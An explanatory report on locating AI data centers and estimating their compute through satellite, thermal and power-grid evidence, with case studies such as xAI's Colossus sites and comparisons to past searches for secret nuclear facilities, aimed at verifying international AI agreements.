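Epoch AI has carried out the most extensive public search for AI data centers. In November 2025, its map covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of the AI computing in operation, with a wide 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because companies take time to install the chips they receive.

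This progress depended heavily on public information. The researchers learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media, other databases and their own earlier work. They use satellite images to confirm the location and follow construction. When they can't find a site in the images, they use AI tools to search for documents such as permits, which often give a more precise address.

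Satellite images have occasionally revealed data centers that the researchers weren't looking for. While searching for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. This shows that a trained person can recognize an unfamiliar data center from above, but the researchers were looking at only one business park, which they already associated with data centers.

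The 46% therefore doesn't measure how well a satellite search works. It could be too high, because public records led the researchers to sites that they might never have noticed in images. But the missing 54% includes many sites that nobody has looked for, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest data centers, covers mostly the United States and generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024.

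Sales records account for more of the chips than the map does. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million went to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Analysts can use ownership figures to work out whose buildings to look for, but not which buildings hold the chips.

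### Arguments about searching from scratch

A report by the Federation of American Scientists says that satellite images are "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", and that even very large data centers may have buildings too generic to recognize. It calls automated detection "primarily conceptual" because a program would need many training images and a reliable way to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

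Some of these difficulties apply mainly to outsiders with little money. Recent sharp images are expensive and hard to obtain, according to the report, but this is much less of a problem for a government with its own satellites. Generic buildings are a more serious problem. A plain roof can belong to almost any industry, so analysts have to identify the building from the equipment around it, which varies between companies and countries. A substation next to a large hall may serve a different customer.

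The Federation also reports that Heim and Pilz expressed doubts in late 2024 about using satellite images to track the spread of computing power. It describes the objection that images don't reliably show the number of chips, their type or how much electricity they use. This limits what analysts can learn about a data center after finding it. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, raise a doubt about the search itself. They accept that cooling equipment might distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones, but expect that a state could hide the difference fairly easily.

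Others are more optimistic. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, lists remote sensing first among the methods a state could use without another's cooperation. They expect unauthorized data centers to be recognizable by their appearance and heat. Baker and colleagues are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, arguing that satellite and aerial images help most when combined with inspections of suspicious sites.

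Researchers have already automated similar searches. *Power Plant Classification from Remote Imaging with Deep Learning* (2021) used free, medium-resolution images to distinguish types of power plants, as a first step toward classifying other industrial sites. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) used satellite images to build a dataset of solar and wind energy sites and their spread over time. These projects show that software can process images of very large areas. But solar farms and wind turbines are much easier to find than data centers, because rows of dark panels and tall towers look similar in every country and few other structures resemble them.

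An automated search could probably produce a list of suspicious buildings, at least for sites well above 10 MW. Clymer's program is already more than a concept, but it has not shown that a search would find nearly all the large sites in an unfamiliar country, or that the list would be short enough to check.

Automated search could help most in finding data centers between 10 and 100 MW. Larger sites tend to attract news coverage, and Epoch AI says that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Below 10 MW, images alone become much less useful. A site with 5,000 H100s, for example, draws about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The paper therefore favors tracking chips from the factory onward.

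A fairly cheap experiment could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could run a classifier over a US state where permits and electricity records identify nearly all the large data centers, keep those sites out of its training data, and count how many it missed and how many ordinary buildings it flagged. A second trial in a country with different building styles would show how much the classifier's accuracy depended on American designs.

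## Estimating what a data center holds and whether it is running

A data center's roof hides its chips, but the equipment that removes their heat usually stands outside. Analysts count this equipment to estimate how much power the chips could use, and from that, how much computing the building could hold. Thermal images can sometimes show whether the equipment is working, which suggests whether the chips are running.

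### What the equipment looks like from above

The Federation of American Scientists describes how each part of a large data center looks in optical images, using mostly US examples. The table lists these descriptions with the pixel size an analyst needs for each part.

| Feature | Appearance | Pixel size needed | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Largest building on the site, with a flat or gently sloping roof, often pale | 10 m to notice, 50 cm to examine | Warehouse or factory |
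| Substation | Gray lot with steel frames and boxy transformers | 50 cm | Switchyard, or a neighbor's substation |
| Backup generators | Rows of thin rectangles beside the hall, without fans | 50 cm | Chillers or storage containers |
| Gas turbines | Neat rows with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | A separate power plant |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans on top | 50 cm | Cooling for a factory |
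| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans on top | Under 30 cm to count the fans | Backup generators |

Fans are the most useful detail. Chillers and backup generators both look like pale boxes in rows, but only the chillers have fans. The cooling tower fans at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, are 5.5 m wide, which makes them 11 pixels across even in a 50 cm image. A chiller fan 1 m wide would be only two pixels across at 50 cm and three at 30 cm, so counting chiller fans requires the sharpest commercial images.

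Some of the equipment is out of sight. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, so only their cooling towers are visible. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the substation may be indoors too.

Cryptocurrency mines are probably the hardest buildings to rule out. They often have few backup generators, since a mine loses only some income in a power cut. But a site with few generators could also be an AI data center, because according to Epoch AI, the largest ones increasingly have much less backup power than they use at their peak.

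### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI's cooling model estimates how much heat a cooling unit can remove, based on the unit's type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the area it takes up. The researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and used them to fit separate statistical models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. Multiplying the capacity of one unit by the number of units gives the cooling capacity of the whole site.

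Some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so Epoch AI divides by a "cooling overhead" to find the IT power:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The facility as a whole needs more power than this, mainly to run the cooling:

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has evidence of a different value.

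The number of chips follows from the IT power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and network parts in each server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, accounts for the computing hardware outside the AI servers. For servers with Nvidia's GB200 chips, the two multiply to about 1.74. At 1,200 watts per chip, a site with 100 MW of IT power could therefore hold:

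100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) = about 47,900 chips

Each of these chips is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the site would have roughly 121,000 H100-equivalents.

When the chip type is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that was running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s.

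### How accurate the cooling model is

How much heat a cooling unit removes depends on how its owner runs it. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, a unit's true capacity could be as much as double or as little as half the model's estimate. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it could check the model's result against another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the result was between 77% and 118% of that estimate.

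Epoch AI initially found larger errors and tuned the model using the same reference figures, so those comparisons are not an independent test. For a new site, it is safer to assume the model's usual margin of error, which is a factor of 1.4 in about 80% of cases.

In two cases Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were very close. One was a building at Google's Omaha site with seven cooling towers, each with two fans. The model estimated its capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW by the industry's usual rule.

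But even a correct measurement of the cooling can mislead an analyst about how much power the chips use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each of the site's three completed buildings, which is too far below 210 MW for ordinary overheads to explain. Google may have installed spare towers or sized them for unusually hot days. An analyst with only the image of the towers could easily have concluded that the building held more than twice as many chips.

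Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers, and the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts (GW), unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. Epoch AI does not apply the cooling model to Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans to count.

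Where the cooling is hidden, analysts can estimate power from floor area instead. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) does this for large American sites. The method works only if the buildings use similar amounts of power per square meter. The main building at Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, covers about 70,000 m², and Epoch AI puts the site's IT power at 340 MW, or nearly 5 kilowatts (kW) per square meter. The Ajman data center in the UAE has a planned capacity of 100 MW on 100,000 m², or 1 kW per square meter. An analyst who applied Ajman's ratio to Colossus would underestimate its power by a factor of almost five.

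### Working the method on Colossus

Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to count them separately. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI used the cooling equipment to estimate the facility's capacity at about 200 to 500 MW, a range that includes the published figure of 300 MW.

The range is more informative as a number of chips, so the table converts it. The table assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 and that every chip is an H100, which uses about 1.3 kW including its share of the server, or 1.48 kW with IT overhead added.

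| Assumed facility power | IT power | H100s the site could run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW, low estimate | 143 MW | 96,000 |
| 300 MW, published | 214 MW | 145,000 |
| 500 MW, high estimate | 357 MW | 241,000 |

xAI reported 200,000 chips at the site, which is within the range but well above what 300 MW could support under these assumptions. The likely reason is that 300 MW was not the site's whole supply. It was the amount of grid power xAI had requested from the local utility, and the company also had gas turbines. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, counts 12 remaining turbines in satellite images, with a combined capacity of about 198 MW. Together with the grid connection, that makes roughly 500 MW.

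Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now gives 340 MW of IT power and 276,000 H100-equivalents, from a mix of H100s, H200s and B200s. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the facility would need 476 MW, close to the top of the earlier range. The cooling estimate included the correct figure, but its agreement with 300 MW was partly a coincidence.

Substations provide a second, rougher estimate. The utility had published a satellite image that labeled one planned substation at Colossus as 150 MW. The Federation saw a third substation of about the same size in a later image and inferred that it could also supply 150 MW, which the utility's plans confirmed. The inference relied on the utility's label for a similar substation nearby, and an analyst studying a secretive state would rarely have such a label.

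Epoch AI prefers to combine several kinds of evidence. For Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI campus in Texas, it had six estimates of power capacity per building, some from direct reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

### A better test at Colossus 2

The company's second site in Memphis, Colossus 2, allows a stronger check because SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later published figures for it. In an image from September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support 200 MW. The prospectus for SpaceX's 2026 share offering described the first group of chips at the site as about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this figure to cover only the servers, which would put the site's IT power for those chips at 239 MW. On that reading, the estimate based on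 the chillers was about a sixth too low.

By June 2026 the site had grown about fourfold. Epoch AI estimated that it could support about 850 MW of IT power based on its cooling equipment, and about 900 MW based on its power equipment. The figure based on the prospectus was 946 MW, so the cooling estimate was again low, by about 10%. This test wasn't blind either, because Epoch AI had both the images and the prospectus when it settled on its figures.

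Satellite images also helped test Musk's claim that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. In January 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that they showed only about 350 MW of cooling at the site. Even at double that estimate, the largest error Epoch AI considers possible, the cooling capacity would have been only 700 MW. Later evidence supported the images, with Epoch AI putting the site's IT power at 239 MW that January and 490 MW in April.

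A count of a data center's cooling units gives a rough upper limit on how much computing it can run, because chips without cooling soon overheat. This holds only if the analyst has identified the units correctly and none are hidden. The count doesn't give a lower limit, because a company can install the cooling months before the chips arrive.

### What the chip type does to the estimate

Even a perfect measurement of IT power leaves the amount of computing uncertain, because computing per watt varies. Google has an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW at Omaha, and Epoch AI expects 904,000 on 395 MW there in the third quarter of 2028. Each watt would then support 2.7 times as much computing.

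The difference is much greater between individual buildings. Epoch AI assigns 79 MW to each but assumes that the newer ones contain newer versions of TPUs, Google's AI chips.

| Building | Start of operation | Added H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 1,980 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 1,650 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 710 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 260 |
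| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 200 |

By these figures, the fifth building would do ten times as much computing as the first with the same power and cooling. The last two rows are projections for buildings that Google had not started by May 2026, and they depend on how quickly chips improve. Even the first three rows differ by a factor of almost three. Guessing the wrong generation of chips can therefore cause a larger error than miscounting the cooling towers.

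The owner could also replace the chips in an old building. If Google put the chips projected for the fifth building into the first, the first building's computing power would rise tenfold, but its roof and cooling towers could look the same.

### Checking what builders announce

Optical images are more reliable for following construction, because an analyst only has to recognize a wall or a steel frame. They can also be used to check a company's announcement. In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers announced that it had broken ground on a data center in Ajman with 20 data halls of 5 MW each. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and freshly disturbed earth, which supports the claim that Khazna had broken ground.

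On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with an image from April 3, in which large parts of the site were still bare ground and the foundations were unfinished. Images from May 28 and June 10, after the announcement, show workers still covering the foundations with what looks like concrete. The steel frame was not close to complete until August, and even then its eastern end was missing. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but if the term has its usual meaning, the announcement was at least about four months early.

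Khazna also changed its opening date. It first promised a working data center by the third quarter of 2025, within 15 months, though most take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation. In April it said it would finish the first phase in December 2026. The Federation considers this much more realistic given the pace of work in the images.

### Counting turbines at Colossus

At Colossus, overhead images revealed gas turbines that xAI had not disclosed and was using to generate its own electricity. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers, arranged for SouthWings to fly over the site. Photographs from the flight showed 35 turbines, far more than people had known about. The law center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) puts their combined capacity at 422 MW, about the same as a nearby public power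 plant.

None of the 35 turbines had an air permit at the time. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, writes in a letter to Musk that xAI applied in January 2025 to run 15 turbines and did not get the permit until that July. The county health department had maintained that the turbines were exempt.

The lawyers' turbine count came from an aircraft, but the Federation argues that a satellite could have provided it too. The Federation counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from October 2025, which was within the number the permit allowed. The aircraft's main advantage was that the lawyers could choose when to fly.

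The number of turbines can change quickly because many arrive on trailers. Court filings cited by Pallone show that the number powering Colossus 2 rose from 27 on March 24, 2026, to 57 on May 9 and 60 in June. An estimate of the site's power supply from a March image would have been badly out of date by May.

### Telling whether a site is running

A finished data center looks much the same whether its chips are running. Cars in the parking lot show only that staff are there. In March 2026, for instance, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) described four buildings as roofed and structurally complete but not yet confirmed as operational, because work continued inside.

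Without thermal images, Epoch AI has to infer when a data center started running from how far construction has progressed. It dated the opening of Omaha's second building to November 19, 2024, because the roof had been on for eight months and the outdoor equipment looked just finished. It didn't describe itself as confident that the building was running until April 2025, after another image had shown no obvious construction. An uncertainty of a few months doesn't matter much for a yearly total, but it matters more if a state has agreed to keep a completed data center switched off.

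Thermal images can help show whether a data center is running, because chillers, transformers and turbines warm up when they work. An analyst compares a unit with an idle one nearby, or with the same unit on an earlier date. Night images are usually easier to interpret, since the Sun isn't heating the roofs.

Thermal imaging provided a check on how many turbines were running at Colossus. After the first flight, the mayor of Memphis said xAI had told him that it was operating only 15 of the 35. The lawyers then sent up a second flight with a thermal camera, and Southern Environmental Law Center's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that 33 turbines were giving off significant heat. The center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* dates the flight to April 24, 2025.

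A photographer in the airplane took those images with a handheld camera, according to *Inside the reporting* by the news organization Floodlight. Floodlight later used a thermal drone to film turbines at the Mississippi site that powers Colossus 2. Epoch AI also sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data center has started up. These cases show that thermal imaging works at close range, but turbines are easy to detect because their exhaust is hundreds of degrees hot. A chiller may be only slightly warmer than the air around it.

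### What thermal satellites can add

SatVu, the British company that operates HotSat-2, advertises its 3.5 m thermal images for monitoring data centers. SatVu (2025) published an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and claimed that heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's satellites can detect a data center starting up, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. One image covers 16 km², enough for nearly any campus.

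These are a vendor's claims, and some of the advertising is misleading. SatVu described the Rockdale image as showing "near-real-time activity", but the image was about two years old when the company released it in December 2025. HotSat-1, SatVu's first satellite, took the image before its camera failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. ESA's *About HotSat-1* lists the satellite as operational only from June to December 2023. SatVu also says its monitoring works regardless of weather, but cloud blocks infrared light.

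The Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that SatVu didn't disclose which mine the image shows. Neither of SatVu's articles compares the image with the mine's electricity use. That comparison would be a useful test. Bitcoin mines in Texas sometimes shut down when electricity is expensive, so SatVu could photograph one both running and shut down within a few days and check the images against its power records.

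The company now has newer satellites, and the World Meteorological Organization lists one of them, HotSat-2, as operational. In May, SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presented the satellite's first images, which show two oil refineries and a gas plant but no data center. HotSat-2 photographed one of the refineries, in Cuba, on April 25, two days before the government announced that it was making products from domestic crude oil. SatVu promises this kind of early warning for data centers, but their equipment is much cooler than a refinery's.

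SatVu has released the first images from its third satellite, HotSat-3 (SatNews, *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises*, 2026). The company hopes eventually to offer up to 20 visits a day (Lagonsin, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, 2026).

The closest independent evidence comes from ordinary buildings. *Energy Mapping of Existing Building Stock in Cambridge using Energy Performance Certificates* (2024) used drone thermal images of two colleges to test how coarse the images could be before they lost information. Identifying unusual warm or cold spots properly required pixels of 1 m or smaller, but pixels of 1 to 6 m were enough to detect hot areas of a building's surface. Camera angle affected the results even more than pixel size.

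If the same holds for data centers, 3.5 m images could show that a row of chillers is warm but probably not which chillers are working, because a chiller the size of a 12 m shipping container would fill only two or three pixels. The images would still be enough to tell a running hall from an empty one, which is the more important question. The comparison is loose, though, because the colleges had nothing like a data center's cooling equipment.

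### Why heat doesn't easily convert into megawatts

SatVu's images might show that a site is running without showing how much power it uses. Most of the heat leaves in moving air, and the camera mainly detects the metal around it. Cooling towers are especially hard to measure because they remove much of their heat by evaporating water, so two towers with similar surface temperatures could be removing very different amounts of heat.

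HotSat-2 also isn't designed to measure temperatures as accurately as some satellites with much larger pixels. Its camera uses infrared light with wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). The satellites with larger pixels measure sea surface temperature by comparing two longer wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometers, to correct for water vapor in the air. This difference matters less for comparing two chillers in one image, which are under nearly the same air, than for comparing images from different nights.

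A roof can also be warm for reasons unrelated to computing. A 2026 study used satellite data to link AI data centers to warmer land around them, but some independent researchers attributed much of the warming to putting any building on empty land, not to the computing (Fortune, 2026). Masley points out in a critique of the study that these satellites measure the temperature of whatever surface they see, including the roof. A dark roof in the sun is hot even when the building is empty. Analysts can reduce this problem by using night images and looking at the cooling units instead of the roof.

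Even if thermal images revealed a data center's exact power use, a single image could mislead. Epoch AI attributes the gap between a site's average power use and its capacity to idle time and maintenance, and an image taken during maintenance could make a full data center look half empty. Analysts would need many images to estimate normal use, and cloud cover would make them harder to collect.

### What no image shows

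Optical images taken before the roof goes on can reveal a little about the inside of a data center. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the foundations might show how many rows of racks the builders plan, which would help analysts estimate capacity. The images wouldn't show which chips were later installed, so analysts would need other evidence for that, such as inspections or chip records.

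Images also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving an existing one to customers. The same chips can do both, and both turn electricity into heat. A company could serve customers for months and then switch to training without changing anything outside. This would be a serious gap in monitoring if an agreement limited training but allowed companies to keep running existing models.

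The user of a site can also change without any sign in satellite images. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all of the computing capacity at Colossus, one of the world's largest AI data centers, which SpaceX's competing AI division had built for its own models. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* satellite explorer includes an image from June 15 and notes no major changes since February apart from some solar panels beside the facility.

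Several companies can also share one site. Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceX's AI division all use Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Adding up the computing power in a company's buildings therefore doesn't show how much it has available, because the company may rent much more from others or rent out what it owns, and the terms are often secret.

Research advances are even harder to detect, because they may need no new construction. If a company found a training method that needed a third as much computing, a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do work that had previously taken 300,000. The company could start using the method overnight with no visible change in the halls, cooling units or heat.

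## Looking for sites that someone is trying to hide

Nobody has published a confirmed case of a hidden AI data center, so the best evidence on how a search for one might go comes from nuclear monitoring. Governments have spent more than sixty years looking for secret reactors and uranium enrichment plants.

### What gave away secret nuclear sites

In about 2001, Syria began building a reactor near al-Kibar, close to the Euphrates River, to make plutonium for weapons. The *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) says that the first clues were contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists. By 2003 US officials thought the contacts were probably about nuclear work, but they did not know where the work was happening. In 2005 new information pointed to a region in eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite images of that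 region and found a large building that they couldn't explain.

The building was already complete on the outside. It had no visible power supply, ventilation or cooling system, and Syria had added light walls and a false roof to disguise its shape. In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in these photographs to the satellite images and concluded that the building was a reactor. Israel bombed it that September, shortly before it could have started operating.

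Satellite images therefore narrowed the search from a region to one building, but other intelligence started the search and settled the question. The images became more useful once analysts knew what they were looking at. Together with the ground photographs, they showed pipes that carried cooling water up a canyon from the river. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, reports that old public images with a coarse resolution of 80 to 250 m later made it possible to date the start of construction to about late July 2001.

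Iran put its Fordow enrichment plant in tunnels near the city of Qom. Inspectors were already visiting its enrichment plant at Natanz, so Western intelligence services expected Iran to build a second one in secret and looked for it. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), officials said they had known about the site for several years and had watched its construction, but they didn't say what first led them there. The US government's talking points, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, say that new information in 2009 increased the government's confidence that the site was for enrichment, so it had apparently been less sure of this while it watched the tunnels.

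Outsiders with commercial images misjudged the purpose of the site even after the announcement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had images showing that work began in 2002, stopped in 2004 and resumed in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). Brannan, in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, concluded from images that Fordow began as one of Iran's many military tunnels and that Iran probably converted it after March 2005. But documents from the Iranian nuclear archive that Israel seized in 2018 show that Iran was building an enrichment plant there from as early as 2002, according to FDD (2019), a Washington research institute. Brannan's reading was reasonable, because a tunnel entrance looks much the same whatever is behind it. The IAEA used an inspection and meetings in October 2009 to verify what Iran was building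 (IAEA, 2009).

The Soviet Union put three plutonium reactors and a reprocessing plant inside a mountain at Krasnoyarsk-26, in Siberia. Even so, by 1965 US intelligence had correctly identified all the Soviet centers that produced material for nuclear weapons, according to a CIA journal article that Pabian quotes. The same article says that a lack of reliable sources on the ground left significant gaps in US knowledge of the Soviet program.

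China, by contrast, built its missile silo fields in the open. In June 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute reported finding about 120 silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, using commercial images from Planet. Construction had begun a little over a year earlier. Shelters covered many of the silos, but the pattern was easy to recognize because the sites were nearly identical and stood in a regular grid about 3 km apart. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists found a second field a few weeks later.

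| Site | Work began | Identified | Role of satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | About 1950 | By 1965 | Important, but with gaps |
| al-Kibar | 2001 | 2007 | Found the building but not its purpose |
| Fordow | 2002 | Announced in 2009, known to governments earlier | Followed construction but did not show its purpose |
| Yumen silo field | 2020 | 2021 | Led the discovery |

Pabian concludes that attempts to hide sites from satellites are "rarely completely successful". The record of discovered sites can't fully support this, because it doesn't include sites that nobody has found. It also leaves out the time analysts have wasted on ordinary buildings. A suspected enrichment plant that they investigated in Syria turned out to be a cotton mill, and the round foundations of a hotel in Iran looked like those of a reactor.

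### How far the comparison holds for data centers

A satellite could photograph the construction of a hidden data center without showing what the building was for, as with al-Kibar and Fordow. Analysts would therefore need a reason to suspect the site, which could come from human sources, intercepted messages or purchasing records.

Large data centers are easier to find than these nuclear sites in some respects. Al-Kibar had no power lines because Syria did not intend it to generate electricity, and enrichment centrifuges use little power. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs about 130 MW around the clock and releases nearly all of it as heat.

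Other differences favor whoever is hiding the site. Nuclear work leaves physical evidence that inspectors can collect, such as the particles of enriched uranium found in samples from Natanz. AI chips leave nothing comparable, and their owner can move them to another building. Thousands of ordinary data centers also use much the same equipment, whereas a reactor is unusual anywhere.

Identifying a hidden site can also take years. US analysts found the building at al-Kibar four or five years after work began and identified it after six. The largest AI data centers take less than two years to build, so one that took six years to identify could have been running for four.

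### The traces of a large hidden site

Underground construction produces a lot of broken rock. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 20,000 H100s and their cooling need at least 5,000 m² of floor. If the rooms are 6 m high, the builders have to remove:

5,000 m² × 6 m = 30,000 m³

Broken rock takes up roughly 50% more space than solid rock, so the excavated rock would fill 45,000 m³. Piled 3 m deep, it would cover 15,000 m², or 150 pixels in Sentinel-2's free images. Trucks carrying 15 m³ each would need 3,000 trips to remove it. Digging access tunnels would produce more rock. An analyst would probably notice digging on this scale but could easily mistake it for a mine or a road tunnel, as Fordow shows. Archived images can show excavation that finished before anyone was looking for it.

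Satellites are much less likely to photograph the deliveries. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so the servers for 20,000 chips weigh around 325 tonnes, perhaps 20 truckloads. Transformers and chillers are bulkier, but a satellite would still have to pass at the right moment. Sales and shipping records are a better way to detect deliveries. In 2002, at least three years before analysts found the building at al-Kibar, US intelligence learned that North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria.

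Power is harder to hide because it passes through the rest of the grid, where a utility's meters record it. Iran and Iraq both disguised the electricity connections of enrichment plants, which can mislead an analyst looking at the site itself but doesn't affect those meters. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s would draw an average of 32 MW with cooling. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity that 32 MW would be less than a fifth of their load, and inspectors could visit all of them.

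A site with its own power plant would not appear in the grid's records, but satellites might see the plant, its fuel deliveries or its exhaust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more pessimistic about using power to find hidden sites, arguing that a state could secretly supply hundreds of megawatts to a group of smaller sites, though not easily.

Waste heat shows that a site is running, within the limits of thermal imaging. Analysts combined thermal and optical images to study the enrichment plant at Yongbyon in North Korea. Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 m wide, far too coarse to show a cooling unit, but they revealed a warm spot at one corner of the plant in September 2014. Analysts checked sharper optical images of that corner and found two banks of three small cooling units. An image from the previous January showed white patches beside both banks,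 probably water vapor that had frozen as it left the units, which suggested that both banks were already working. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reports that researchers later used finer thermal images to help confirm that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again.

At both North Korean sites, the analysts already knew where to look and what the buildings were for. Heat from an unfamiliar building could come from many kinds of industry. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds that such data centers are easier to detect while they are being built or serviced than while they are running.

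People who build or work at a site can also reveal it, and they may know its purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend whistleblower programs for this reason. But smaller sites employ fewer people who could report them, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that even inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden sites whose staff keep them secret.

### Splitting one project across many small sites

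Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In distributed training, they divide the work among several groups of chips in different places. With a method called DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. This needs far less communication, so ordinary long-distance network links can be enough. However, each group needs enough memory for the whole model, and the training may take more computing in total. Nobody has published how much more it takes for the biggest models.

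*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, and satellite searches become unreliable below about 10 MW. The paper argues that a state could afford the split even if it made training 30% more expensive.

A satellite search fails when computing is spread across many small sites, mainly because there are so many similar buildings. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 0.1 MW, many times the number above 10 MW. Sharper images would not help much, because small data centers use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

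But using more sites also gives investigators more chances to find one. If each of 20 sites had a 5% chance of discovery, and the chances were independent, the probability of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Finding one site would show that someone was breaking the rules, and investigators could then trace its network connections, suppliers and staff. Finding it might not reveal the other sites or stop the training.

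### Finding small sites through the power grid

Parshall examines whether electricity data could reveal sites that satellites miss. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that one draft treaty would allow without registration. The chips and the rest of their servers draw about 16 kW, and Parshall adds 60% for cooling:

16 kW × 1.6 = about 26 kW

That is about as much as 20 American homes use, so the site would stand out immediately on a residential meter. On a commercial meter, its steady load could reveal it. Utilities measure steadiness with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. Most businesses have a load factor of about 0.5, while chips that train continuously have one close to 1.

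Few commercial buildings have such a steady load. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9, and a national model of US buildings had almost none. If the sample's rate held for all of the roughly 492,000 US buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check, while the model implies fewer than ten. Both figures are for buildings that use about twice as much power as a 16-chip site, so they are only a rough guide to the smallest sites.

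Utilities already search for loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters. A difference larger than normal losses suggested theft. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 illegal sites at the peak, each drawing about 20 to 40 kW. BC Hydro eventually reduced the theft by more than 80% but did not eliminate it.

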